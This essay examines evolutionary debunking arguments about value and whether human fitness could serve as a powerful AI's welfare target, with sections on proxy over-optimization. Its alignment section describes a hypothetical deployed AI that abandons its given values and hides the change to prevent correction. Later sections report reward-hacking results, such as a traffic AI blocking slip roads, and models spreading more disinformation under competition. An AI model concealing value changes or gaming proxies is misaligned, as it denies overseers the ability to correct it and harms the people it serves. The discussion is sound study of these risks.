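Realists can instead say that natural selection favored true beliefs about value. Derek Parfit suggested that selection may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons, just as it made cheetahs fast. On this view, our ancestors had more descendants because they could see what was really worth doing.

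Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better, namely that value judgements helped our ancestors because of the behaviour they caused. Parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of the children survived. The judgement worked like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface, and it would have helped whether or not it was true.

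Her hypothesis is simpler because it needs no independent truths about value. It is also clearer. An ancestor who failed to notice a leopard could get eaten, but realists haven't explained how failing to notice a truth about value would hurt anyone. Her hypothesis also explains more, including tendencies we now reject. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and few realists would say that this tendency evolved because outsiders really do matter less.

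Street escapes the dilemma by giving up realism. In her view, living things came to value some things over others because doing so helped them survive, and nothing was valuable until they did. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she has one after testing all her values against each other. If values depend on our attitudes, many of which selection supplied, there is no independent truth for selection to have led us away from. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) compare this with etiquette. Evolution couldn't debunk the rules of etiquette, because our own attitudes settle what those rules are.

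On Street's view, people can still be wrong about value. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if that judgement conflicts with the rest of her values and wouldn't survive reflection. But the view also has the uncomfortable implication that a species of thoughtful lions might be right to kill its stepchildren, by the only standards available to it.

### Whose good, and what is it?

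De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to use debunking more selectively. They take up a problem raised by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who found it equally rational to pursue only one's own good and to give everyone's good the same weight, and saw no way to choose between them.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer think that evolution gives us a reason to choose impartiality over self-interest. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, so it discredits the belief that they are right to do so. It doesn't seem to explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, which would have led our ancestors to give food and time to other people's children. They suggest that people discovered this principle by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it solved practical problems,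 but once people had it, they could also use it to find truths that didn't help them pass on their genes.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, replies that the principle requires us to weigh everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To apply it, we need beliefs such as "pain is bad for people", and these are among the easiest to explain by natural selection. If evolution discredits a father's belief that he may put his daughter first, it also discredits his belief that her toothache is bad for her, and we couldn't apply the principle because we wouldn't know what is good for anyone.

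De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed the gap. They answered that if evolution can explain away every theory of welfare, none has an advantage over the others, so the debate can go on as before. Kahane compares this to a debate among cult members about why their leader is great. If they find out that they think he is great only because somebody brainwashed them, they should stop debating and conclude that they have no reason to think so.

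Selection also explains some theories of welfare better than others. It doesn't obviously explain the view that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God. Someone who kept only the beliefs that evolution can't explain might become a utilitarian who wants to maximise celibacy. Kahane remarks that Singer's own utilitarianism, which many people find extreme, would look like common sense in comparison.

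The impartial principle may not be safe either. In his earlier paper, Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard is nothing special, so if he is going to count grass, he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting the first lawn was pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if concern for our relatives is only an evolved habit, extending it to everyone doesn't make it more reliable.

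Some realists defend the belief that pain is bad by assuming that it's true. If pain is bad, then selection gave us a true belief, even though the belief didn't spread because it was true. This sounds circular, but its defenders point out that nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without relying on eyesight or something like it. Kahane leaves open whether this reasoning is legitimate, but argues that the father can use it too, by starting from the belief that he has special reason to help his daughter.

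That seems to defeat the selective strategy. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, again finds the case for egoism more vulnerable than the case for utilitarian reasons, partly because of assumptions about personal identity. But an argument against egoism doesn't supply an account of welfare, so Kahane's objection remains.

### Can we feel that pain is bad?

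One possible reply is that people know toothache is bad from experiencing it, without needing a theory. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, supports this reply with an unusual account of how pain evolved.

He first distinguishes hating pain from believing that it is bad. An animal that hates pain will already try to avoid it, so the belief adds little. The belief might even do harm, by making the animal so preoccupied with relief that it neglects its young. So if selection explains the belief, it probably does so by explaining the hatred.

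The usual explanation of our hatred of pain is that pain goes with injury, so animals that hated pain got injured less. Bramble asks why injury hurts. Perhaps creatures already hated pain because it was bad and they were in some way responding to that. Then a chance mutation made some of them feel pain when injured. Because they hated pain, they avoided injury better than their rivals did, and the link between injury and pain spread. In this history, natural selection spread that link but didn't create the hatred of pain.

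Bramble admits that the link and the hatred could instead have evolved together. One hated signal for every kind of damage would be more efficient for an animal than a separate aversion to each. He accepts that the debunking argument would then succeed. But he finds this history implausible, because any feeling could have served as the signal, whereas pain seems to *deserve* our hatred.

This is weak evidence, because if selection produced a feeling that makes animals stop what they are doing and get away, we would expect them to find it thoroughly hateful. Unlike the joint history, Bramble's history also assumes that simple creatures felt pain before it had anything to do with injury, and that they hated it because it was bad. It is unclear what would have caused their pain, or how its badness could have affected them.

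Feeling pain is also different from detecting that it is bad. You know by introspection that you are in pain and what the pain is like. Kahane, who finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, argues that a debunker can accept that you know this. The debunker questions the further belief that the feeling is bad independently of anyone's attitudes.

Street doubts that pain's badness is independent in this way. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. She imagines a drug that goes further and makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, such as wanting to walk, but it would be odd to tell him that a sensation he enjoys is bad for him in itself. If someone answers that a sensation he enjoys isn't really pain, they are treating dislike as part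 of what makes a sensation pain, so its badness still depends on his attitude.

Even if Bramble is right, his reply covers only pleasure and pain. It would not support a fitness-based concept of welfare, because nobody feels their inclusive fitness fall when a cousin decides not to have children.

### If welfare depends on what people want

A utilitarian could accept Street's view about welfare without accepting it about morality. Morality would remain objective, so torturing someone would be wrong whatever anyone thought about it. But what is good or bad for a person would depend on that person's attitudes.

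On this hybrid view, a man with toothache who believes that the pain is bad for him is right, because his dislike of it makes it bad. Selection explains why he dislikes the pain, but it hasn't misled him. If selection had made people enjoy the sensation, the sensation would have been good for them, and they would have been right about that too.

The hybrid view answers an argument that Kahane makes against utilitarians. If they keep objective values, he says, they lose the belief that pain is bad. If they base values on people's attitudes, they regain that belief but can hardly defend equal concern for everyone, since most people's attitudes favour themselves and those close to them. Treating morality and welfare differently lets utilitarians keep both the belief that pain is bad and equal concern for everyone.

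There are independent reasons to think that welfare depends on attitudes. It would be strange if something were good for a woman who didn't want or enjoy it, and who still wouldn't if she were fully informed and thinking clearly. And to find out whether a life of burglary was good for the burglar, you would have to know something about what he wanted, which you wouldn't need to know to decide whether the burglaries were wrong. Without such reasons, appealing to attitudes could look like a convenient dodge. If evolution explained why people believe in God, a theologian couldn't rescue the belief by announcing that God's existence depends on our attitudes.

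A harder problem is that the theory itself claims it is good for people to get what they want. That claim doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, and someone might try to debunk it as well. A defender can reply that selection was unlikely to produce this belief. Hunger gets people to eat without any general belief in satisfying desires, and satisfying some desires, such as for a friend's husband, may have reduced fitness. This reply is plausible but speculative, like most claims about what selection did not favour.

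The reply works better than Bramble's, but only for people who already find this kind of theory attractive. It doesn't help someone who thinks friendship is good even for a person who doesn't want any. It also has the problems of desire theories, such as the one raised by Parfit's addict case. If only informed desires count, knowing that you dislike toothache doesn't settle whether it is bad for you.

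If welfare depends on attitudes, fitness is good only for people who want it, such as a man who dreams of founding a dynasty.

### Acting on a debunked belief

In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty* (2022), Mogensen and MacAskill accept for the sake of argument that evolution undermines our beliefs about welfare, but argue that people can often go on acting as before. A debunking argument should lower our confidence that pain is bad, but not to zero, because the argument itself might be mistaken.

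Their example involves an evil mastermind who will electrocute two people unless you electrocute a third. A utilitarian tells you to do it, because one person suffers instead of two. A deontologist, who thinks that some acts are wrong even when they prevent more harm, tells you to refuse. Suppose that debunking arguments have left you 70% confident in utilitarianism, 30% confident in deontology and only 30% confident that pain is bad. Each view scores the two options by how worthwhile they are:

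| View | Probability | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, and pain is bad | 21% | 25 | 5 |
| Deontology, and pain is bad | 9% | 5 | 25 |
| Utilitarianism, and pain doesn't matter | 49% | 15 | 15 |
| Deontology, and pain doesn't matter | 21% | 15 | 15 |
| Expected score | | 16.2 | 13.8 |

You get the expected score by multiplying each view's score by its probability and adding up the results. Electrocuting one person comes out ahead, even though you think pain probably doesn't matter. If pain doesn't matter, it makes no difference what you do, so only the views on which it does matter affect the choice. If q is your confidence that pain is bad, the gap between the two options is

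q × (0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20) = 8q

This is positive for any q above zero. Further doubts about pain make the gap smaller but don't change which option wins.

The result depends on the deontologist caring only about harm. Someone who thinks that electrocuting people without their consent violates their rights, even if it doesn't hurt them, has a reason to refuse in either case. Mogensen and MacAskill represent this by changing the deontologist's scores in the last row of views to 10 for electrocuting and 20 for refusing. The gap is then

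8q − 0.3 × 10 × (1 − q) = 11q − 3

At 30% confidence that pain is bad, electrocuting is still slightly better than refusing, but below about 27%, refusing is better. Doubts about welfare can therefore change what you should do when something other than welfare is also at stake.

Mogensen and MacAskill also consider whether debunking might make bizarre views, such as that pain is good, more credible. Natural selection would hardly have favoured that belief, so nobody can debunk it in the usual way. They reply that it was already extremely implausible and has gained no new support. A theory benefits from debunking only if it already seemed plausible apart from its conflict with the debunked intuitions.

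Their approach gives people a reason to relieve pain, but it doesn't restore the justification for believing that pain is bad. It also gives some weight to every theory of welfare that has any chance of being true, including the fitness view. Suppose an AI is considering a treatment that relieves chronic pain but makes the patient infertile. If it is 30% confident that pain is bad and 1% confident that welfare is fitness, and the stakes are equal on both views, the case for the treatment is 30 times as strong as the case against.

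Debunking probably shouldn't raise that 1% under Mogensen and MacAskill's own test. Much of the fitness view's appeal comes from the thought that survival and children are good, and selection explains that thought at least as easily as it explains our views about pain.

### Fitness needs its own defence

If evolution would have given us an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we all share it is no evidence that it is justified. Debunking therefore undercuts the argument people sometimes make that survival and children must be good for us because nearly everyone values them. Our having evolved to value them doesn't show that they are good for us. Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, considered a similar argument from shared attitudes, in his case attitudes to past and future pain.

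The evolutionary origin of our beliefs about welfare doesn't show that fitness is bad for people or irrelevant to their welfare. Raising children may be one of the best things in many people's lives, and an evolutionary explanation of why they want children doesn't count against that. But wanting children doesn't alone prove that raising them is good for people.

Even if debunking discredits the judgements that count against fitness, it doesn't show that fitness is good for us. That claim is a judgement about value too, so its defenders need a reason to believe it. The reason can't just be that staying alive and having children seem obviously good, because selection explains that kind of judgement best, so debunking would discredit it as well.

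Someone who identifies welfare with fitness has a cleverer reply. If the two are the same, it is unsurprising that selection tracks welfare. Ancestors whose judgements steered them towards fitness left more descendants, so on this view selection made people better at recognising what was good for them, at least in the conditions of the time.

Street answers a general version of this reply, from philosophers who identify goodness with some natural fact. To discover which natural fact it is, they have to rely on their existing judgements about value, which selection shaped. Knowing the correct answer also wouldn't have helped our ancestors reproduce. Anyone who gives this reply is therefore assuming the identity they were supposed to defend. Someone who believed that welfare was sugar could argue the same way, since selection made people good at finding sweet things.

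Dearnaley's evolutionary account of human values is less vulnerable to debunking because it doesn't claim that those values are objectively good. But debunking doesn't support his view that maladaptive values are errors. On Street's view, a person's craving for sugar is a mistake only if it conflicts with other things the person values, such as health. Harm to the person's fitness doesn't make the craving a mistake unless the person cares about fitness.

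### What debunking could do to AI alignment

Dale and Saad argue that these debates matter for alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They think debunking arguments could undermine the whole project, limit which solutions are acceptable, or cause an AI's values to change after its developers have chosen them.

To illustrate the threat to the whole project, Dale and Saad imagine an engineer who is deciding which values to give an AI. She comes across an argument that evolution has made human values deeply and irreparably mistaken. The argument is wrong, but all her evidence suggests that it is right. Dale and Saad think she shouldn't simply build her own values into the system. Telling it to follow the true moral theory wouldn't solve her problem, because that instruction also reflects a value judgement. Choosing fitness would reflect one too.

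It is hard to say what she should do instead, since even deciding to build nothing rests on some view of what matters. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible kind. When an argument implies that almost all our beliefs on a subject are unjustified, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument than to give up the beliefs.

Narrower debunking arguments could still limit what developers should do. For example, a team might plan to align an AI with people's combined preferences but leave out the preferences of digital minds (computer systems that are conscious or otherwise morally important). If the team excludes them only because of a bias that evolved when humans could cooperate only with other humans, it would need to find a better reason or reconsider the exclusion.

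Dearnaley starts from similar premises and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing against giving moral weight to AIs. But explaining why people give moral weight to some beings and not others doesn't establish whether they are right to do so, and developers still have to decide what makes someone's preferences count.

Finally, an AI might encounter debunking arguments itself. Dale and Saad describe a system that behaves well throughout training but never has to deal with such arguments there. Once deployed with internet access, it reads them, concludes that the values its developers gave it are unjustified, and adopts others. It might also hide the change to prevent anyone from reversing it. Developers could try to keep the arguments out of its training data, but a capable system could probably work them out from ordinary facts about biology and standards of good reasoning.

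This scenario is speculative, and Dale and Saad don't report any experiments on how AIs respond to such arguments. They recommend building AIs that err toward changing their values too little rather than too much, and that let people correct them. They also suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AIs with different outlooks, which would act only when most or all of them agree. They favor caution because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a sensible response wouldn't make an otherwise dangerous AI safe.

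## What would a powerful AI do if its target were human fitness?

Suppose a developer is unconvinced by the philosophical objections and gives a powerful AI human fitness as its welfare target. The early results might be very good. Hungry, sick and frightened people tend to lose more children, so the AI would start by growing more food, curing diseases and preventing wars, and nearly everyone would be grateful.

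Eventually the AI would run out of measures like these, but it would still have a target to maximise. It would then turn to changes that raise fitness while making people worse off, because the target gives it no reason to avoid them.

### Why a useful proxy can fail

Suppose a person divides 100 units of effort between reproduction (n) and everything else in life (m). Fitness is n, and welfare is √(n × m), so the best life contains some of both.

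| Reproduction (n) | Everything else (m) | Fitness | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 30 | 46 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A researcher who studied only people with n between 30 and 50 would find that fitness and welfare rise together, and might recommend fitness as a proxy for welfare. An AI that could raise n only slightly, say from 30 to 40, would improve people's welfare, but an AI without that limit would raise n to 100 and leave them no effort for anything else. The formula favors the fitness view, since it assigns zero welfare to anyone who puts no effort into reproduction.

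Even a strong correlation wouldn't prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a system can produce three outputs:

| Output | How often the system produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

With these figures, the correlation between quality and proxy score is about 0.88 across the system's usual outputs. But an optimizer that maximizes the score will always choose C, the worst of the three, which is so rare that it hardly affects the correlation. The correlation between fitness and reported happiness seems to be far weaker than 0.88.

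*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that optimizing a proxy does no harm if it overrates every option by the same amount, because it still ranks them correctly. Errors matter when they are larger for the options that the optimizer favours. This happens in the fitness example, where fitness equals welfare when n is 50 but exceeds it by 60 when n is 90 and by 100 when n is 100.

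*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and is better off with more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all increase forever. The AI's target is fixed, counts only some of the attributes, and increases with each one it counts. The AI keeps improving its score as far as it can.

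Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the target ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise its score. This is why m ends up at zero in the fitness example.

The minimum might not be so bad, so a second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For any level of welfare, however low, optimization will eventually push the person to that level or below it, provided that some attribute missing from the target can fall far enough and that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. It typically becomes bad because of diminishing returns. A tenth child may add less to a parent's life than the second did, while taking the last of the parent's free time. The theorem holds whatever method the AI uses to optimize.

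Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best possible feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the AI's target is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, the AI produces a feed that scores about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a welfare of about 14.1.

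The theorems don't show how soon problems would begin. Fitness also differs from a target that omits most of life, because it indirectly counts friends, health and safety, which all help people raise children. But the AI would protect them only while they remained the most efficient way to increase fitness. If it could bring up healthy children with artificial wombs and robot nannies, the target would give it no reason to leave anyone time for friends.

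### Over-optimized proxies in trained models

Developers already train AI systems on imperfect proxies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that language models optimized for a user's immediate approval often don't serve that user's long-term well-being. Researchers have also measured the effects of optimizing a proxy too hard.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored the stories out of 100, standing in for a human expert whose judgement is good but too expensive to use on every story. Training the small model directly on these scores raised them by 39 points.

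They then trained on a proxy, using Qwen3-8B itself as the marker, with the same instructions as the expert. The expert's marks rose at first but started to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at its best, this training achieved only about 3 points of the 39-point gain, or 8%. In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Training on the expert's marks gained 18 points, and training on the proxy gained about 7 points, or 39% as much, before the marks fell.

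Ye and Benton also found a remedy. When the expert repeatedly corrected the proxy during training, both models achieved the full gain. This is encouraging, but the study covered only two tasks and ran each method once or twice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes other research in which repeated correction slowed over-optimization but helped less each round. The remedy also needs an expert who can tell a good story from a bad one. To correct a fitness target in the same way, someone would have to tell a good life from a bad one without relying on fitness.

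Optimizing a flawed proxy can do much more damage than missing a gain. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after training on such a proxy. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a good lawyer's work.

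Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe an AI that improved an average by making some people worse off. In a simulation, it controlled a few self-driving cars to help regulate motorway traffic. The designers wanted short journeys and used average speed as a proxy, which was sensible because journeys are usually shorter when traffic moves faster. The AI learned to block the slip roads, which sped up traffic on the motorway but meant that drivers waiting to join it could be stuck indefinitely. The score for journey times, where closer to zero is better, went from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. Nobody could have found this flaw by watching ordinary traffic, because human drivers hardly ever block slip roads indefinitely.

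### Five ways to count fitness

An AI can't maximise human fitness until somebody decides what to count. The choice makes a great difference to what the AI would do.

The crudest target is the number of copies of human genes. Cells contain genes whether or not they are part of a person, so the AI could fill warehouses with tanks of human cells. Doctors took cells from Henrietta Lacks, an American cancer patient, in 1951. She died that year, but laboratories around the world still grow her cells, so her fitness by this measure is very high. An AI with this target would protect DNA and the equipment that keeps it intact. It would sacrifice everything else, including the human race, because people use a lot of space and energy that could go to the tanks. Geoffrey Miller once suggested in passing that AI serve the germ line. If the AI did so literally, freezers full of sperm and eggs might be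 enough.

If the target were the number of living descendants, the AI would at least need to keep people alive. Anyone who lived many thousands of years ago and has any descendants today is probably an ancestor of everyone alive, so over the long run this target amounts to the size of the population. The AI would therefore have good reason to prevent wars, epidemics and famines. But if a valley could grow enough food for 1,000 people to eat well or for 2,000 people to survive, the AI would choose 2,000. It would also oppose contraception while there was still room for more people, and it would oppose using land for football pitches if that land could grow food. People would be alive and healthy enough to reproduce, but they would lose their comforts and any say in how many children to have.

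If the target is a share of the gene pool, it must specify whose share. Everyone's share can't rise at once, so an AI that served all humanity would have nothing to increase, but an AI that served one family could increase that family's share. Suppose the family has 10 members in a population of 1,000, a share of 1%. If the AI helps them grow to 100 while everyone else stays at 990, their share rises to about 9%. If it also sterilises everyone else, their share will eventually reach 100%. This target protects the family's line, and with it the human species, but it makes all other people competitors. If several families had such AIs, each AI would have a reason to attack the other families.

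The proper working of each adaptation is a less harmful target, because it requires living people with healthy hearts, good eyesight and the ability to love their children. An AI with this target would be an excellent doctor in many ways. It might also refuse to give anaesthetics, since pain is an adaptation and an anaesthetic stops it working. It would leave people with their jealousy and all the false alarms that Randolph Nesse considers normal. Many adaptations work best in the conditions in which they evolved, so the highest-scoring policy might be to keep people in something like a nature reserve, with enough danger and hunger for fear and appetite to serve their functions.

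Adaptations can also work against each other. In pregnancy, hormones from the placenta tend to raise the mother's blood sugar, while her own insulin lowers it. The AI would have to decide how much each adaptation matters, and the fact that both evolved doesn't settle that.

Finally, the AI could alter people's desires and instincts to fit the modern world. Bostrom suggests that if technology and society stopped changing, humans might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control. An AI with advanced biotechnology could make such changes much faster. But Roger Dearnaley notes that even perfectly adapted values would not be the same thing as fitness.

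An AI with this target would protect the species and remove much of the conflict between what people want and what raises their fitness. Someone with a simple desire theory of welfare might even have to say that the altered people were doing well, since they would be getting what they wanted. But the AI would have sacrificed what people care about now. The translator who loves her work and her Sunday dinners would lose interest in both, and she would probably object if asked first. The altered people might not be happy either, because dissatisfaction can keep someone working towards a goal. The AI would also have to alter people again whenever it made further changes to the world.

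Of the five targets, only the number of gene copies permits human extinction. This is an advantage of the other four, since extinction would be the worst mistake a powerful AI could make. But a developer can prohibit extinction directly, without also telling the AI to maximise the number of people.

### More lives or better lives?

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Ng uses a simple model to show that natural selection can favour a birth rate that makes a population miserable. He defines welfare as enjoyment minus suffering. In the model, an animal that survives to have offspring has a lifetime welfare of 2, and one that dies young has a welfare of −1, since it probably starves or gets eaten.

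Suppose each adult has ten offspring, of which three survive. If each survivor has a welfare of +2 and each offspring that dies has a welfare of −1, the total for the ten is 3 × 2 − 7 × 1 = −1. If each adult has five offspring and two survive, the total is 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 = +1. Selection favours having ten, because three survivors are more than two. The table adds a slower-breeding type to Ng's two cases for illustration. Each line starts with one adult, and reproduction is asexual.

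| Offspring per adult | Survivors per adult | Average welfare of offspring | Total welfare, first generation | Total welfare, tenth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −0.1 | −1 | −19,683 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 512 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

An AI maximizing the number of descendants would choose ten offspring, one maximizing total welfare would choose five, and one maximizing average welfare would choose two. Philosophers disagree about whether total or average welfare matters more, and counting descendants can't settle that disagreement.

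The figures are only illustrative, and Ng was writing about animals. In countries with good medicine, few children die young, and a short human life may well be good overall. For people, very large numbers would more likely lead to crowding, poverty and exhausted parents. But the general point doesn't depend on infant deaths. As Ng remarks, most people wouldn't want a long life and many offspring if they and their offspring had to suffer miserably.

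Ng also finds that in a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect the size at which populations stabilize. A species could therefore have fewer young and suffer much less without its population being any smaller. An AI whose only target was the number of people alive would have no reason to prefer the outcome with less suffering.

### Agents that never play

Even without an AI that aims at fitness, competition might remove much of what makes life good. Bostrom describes two ways this could happen, both involving uploads (working copies of human minds that run on computers).

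In his first scenario, uploads begin to outsource their thinking. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of learning arithmetic. Later she rents a language module to express her thoughts, and then an executive module to make her decisions. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually, the economy may consist of modules working together in systems that aren't conscious. Such a society could be rich and technologically brilliant without containing anyone able to enjoy it.

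In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious but have no fun. People enjoy love, jokes, games, art and dancing because the tendencies behind them were useful to our ancestors. Bostrom sees no guarantee that these tendencies will stay useful. The fittest workers of the future might be those who spend every moment on dull, repetitive tasks.

He argues that this should be taken seriously. People today can afford leisure because economies have grown faster than populations, which has raised average incomes. Populations have grown slowly because human reproduction is slow and most people don't want as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. No economy could keep up, so without limits on copying, average income would fall to roughly what an upload needs to keep running.

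Small differences in efficiency would then lead to large differences in numbers. Suppose one type of upload doubles its numbers every day, and another spends a tenth of its time on play and so grows a tenth more slowly. If they start out equal, the first type outnumbers the second by 8 to 1 after 30 days and by about 1,000 to 1 after 100.

Bostrom sees reasons to doubt the hope that play might survive as a way of showing off. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a healthy peacock can support one, and some human art and humour may have evolved for similar reasons. But uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, much as a bank checks a customer's accounts instead of his watch. Some displays also aren't worth saving. Bostrom mentions ceremonies among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest in which rival chiefs had vast amounts of wealth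 publicly destroyed.

He also doesn't think that being fitter would make the winners deserve their victory. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but it would still be a catastrophe.

Competition can already have a milder effect of this kind on language models. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. After one kind of training, one model wrote social media posts that the audience preferred to its earlier ones 57.5% of the time. The share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, although the researchers had told it to stay truthful. The other model's posts also became more popular, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Competition therefore doesn't always make models less honest, but these audiences rewarded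 whatever persuaded them, including some falsehoods.

Bostrom doubts that people could prevent ruthless competitors from arising. Some people alive today would probably copy themselves as often as they could, and stopping new types from appearing might require a society in which nobody could experiment or change. He proposes changing which traits are fit instead. A government might tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that can enjoy their lives, so that playful agents could compete.

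A single country couldn't do this for long, because rivals that cared only about output would overtake it. He concludes that only a "singleton" could manage it, meaning a world order with one decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He acknowledges the danger that oppression under a singleton could be global and permanent. He doesn't claim that either scenario is likely, only that we have no good reason to trust evolution to avoid them.

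These scenarios involve unguided selection, in which competition between agents produces the result whether or not anyone wants it. If an AI with human fitness as its target had no rivals, it wouldn't need to eliminate every hour of play to survive, so Bostrom's argument from competition doesn't apply to it directly.

His point about usefulness does apply. Love and play helped our ancestors leave descendants, but they may not always be the best way to do that. An AI that valued them only for that purpose would drop them when it found a better way. It could also act much faster than natural selection, since it could plan the change instead of waiting for playful people to leave fewer descendants.

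A fitness target would also spoil Bostrom's remedy. He wants a single authority because, having no rivals, it could protect things that don't maximise fitness. A superintelligent AI might be able to fill that role, but not if developers had told it to maximise fitness.

### Could a designer add limits?

A defender of the fitness target can say that no sensible developer would release an AI that might sterilise people, and that a careful designer would add limits. The AI could raise fitness as far as possible, provided it didn't kill, coerce or deceive anyone, restrict contraception, alter people's desires without their consent or let living standards fall.

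Such an AI would be much safer, but its designer would be using the limits to specify what is good for people, which the fitness target was supposed to do. The ban on restricting contraception, for example, protects people who are better off with fewer children. On the fitness view, people are better off with fewer children only if that leads to more descendants later, so the designer has to rely on another idea of welfare to write the ban.

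The designer also needs that idea to decide where to set a limit. In the example with 100 units of effort, suppose people start at n = 30, with a welfare of about 46. If the designer requires at least 20 units for everything else, the result will be n = 80 and m = 20, and welfare will fall to 40. Requiring at least 50 units will give the best possible result, a welfare of 50. But the designer can't know that 50 is the right number without knowing how welfare depends on n and m, and a designer who knew that could make welfare the target and leave fitness out.

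Laidlaw and colleagues make a similar point about AI training in general. Constraints can stop an AI from exploiting a flawed target, but specifying the constraints correctly may be as hard as specifying the target. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that optimizing an incomplete target can be safe if the AI leaves everything outside the target unchanged. But they note that the set of things to leave unchanged is presumably large and unknown, so a designer might protect sleep and friendship but forget privacy or birdsong.

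Another approach is to keep the AI close to ordinary behaviour, so that it never reaches the extremes where the proxy fails. In the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised the AI for creating situations that rarely arise in ordinary driving. The best version of this penalty improved the score for journey times from −2,280 to −1,150. In their theory, the weight of the penalty should be proportional to

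√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal in ordinary behaviour. This is 0.44 when r is 0.9 and more than 0.99 when r is 0.05. With a correlation as low as 0.05, their guarantee that the AI won't make things worse covers hardly any changes at all. If fitness is only weakly related to welfare, an AI that followed this rule would have to leave people's lives almost as they are. People would be fairly safe, but mainly because the AI was preserving choices they had already made for their own reasons.

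People could also keep revising the target as the AI works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this can lead to steady improvement if the AI doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly, and if people can still correct it. At each step, the target should contain the attributes that people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require. When n is 30, an extra unit of effort adds about 0.76 to welfare if it goes to reproduction and about 0.33 if it goes to everything else, so reproduction is a good target for now. At n = 50, the two are equal. Beyond that, the AI should stop promoting reproduction. Fitness would still be rising at that point, so the people in charge would need some other sign that the increase no longer helped anyone.

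## How else could an AI's welfare target be specified?

Developers who reject fitness as a welfare target still have to choose another, and every candidate has faults. They can still use evolution as evidence about what people need and when people's feelings are likely to mislead them.

### What evolution can contribute

*Evolutionary Conditions of Happiness* (Höffken, 2025) reviews about thirty years of attempts to draw practical advice about happiness from evolution. Three of its claims would be useful to an AI.

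The psychologist Daniel Nettle argues that wanting and enjoying are different processes, and links wanting to the brain's dopamine system and enjoying to its opioid system. Natural selection could have made people expect great pleasure from high status because chasing it helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those ancestors enjoyed having it. If so, someone who has wanted a promotion for ten years may be a poor judge of how much she'll like the job. An AI advising her should also ask people who already do the job how much they like it.

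William von Hippel, another psychologist, points out that modern life is full of things that give an ancient pleasure without the result that made it useful. Watching a television drama, for example, is a bit like hearing a friend's news, but it doesn't build a friendship. Höffken doesn't think this is bad in itself, since it is true of nearly every modern pleasure. It becomes a problem when a pleasure is so easy to get that people become used to it and need more, as with drugs and perhaps some video games and social media.

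Von Hippel also predicts that things such as community, family, getting good at something, food and sex will make most people happy, because similar things helped our ancestors reproduce. Höffken adds that people can meet these needs in many ways and that there are exceptions, though it would be very unusual for someone to care about none of them.

Höffken disagrees with von Hippel's view that community affects people just as it always did. People in foraging bands could leave after a quarrel, while the clans of farming societies often stifled their members as much as they supported them. An AI shouldn't send a woman who has escaped a controlling family back to it because she needs to belong.

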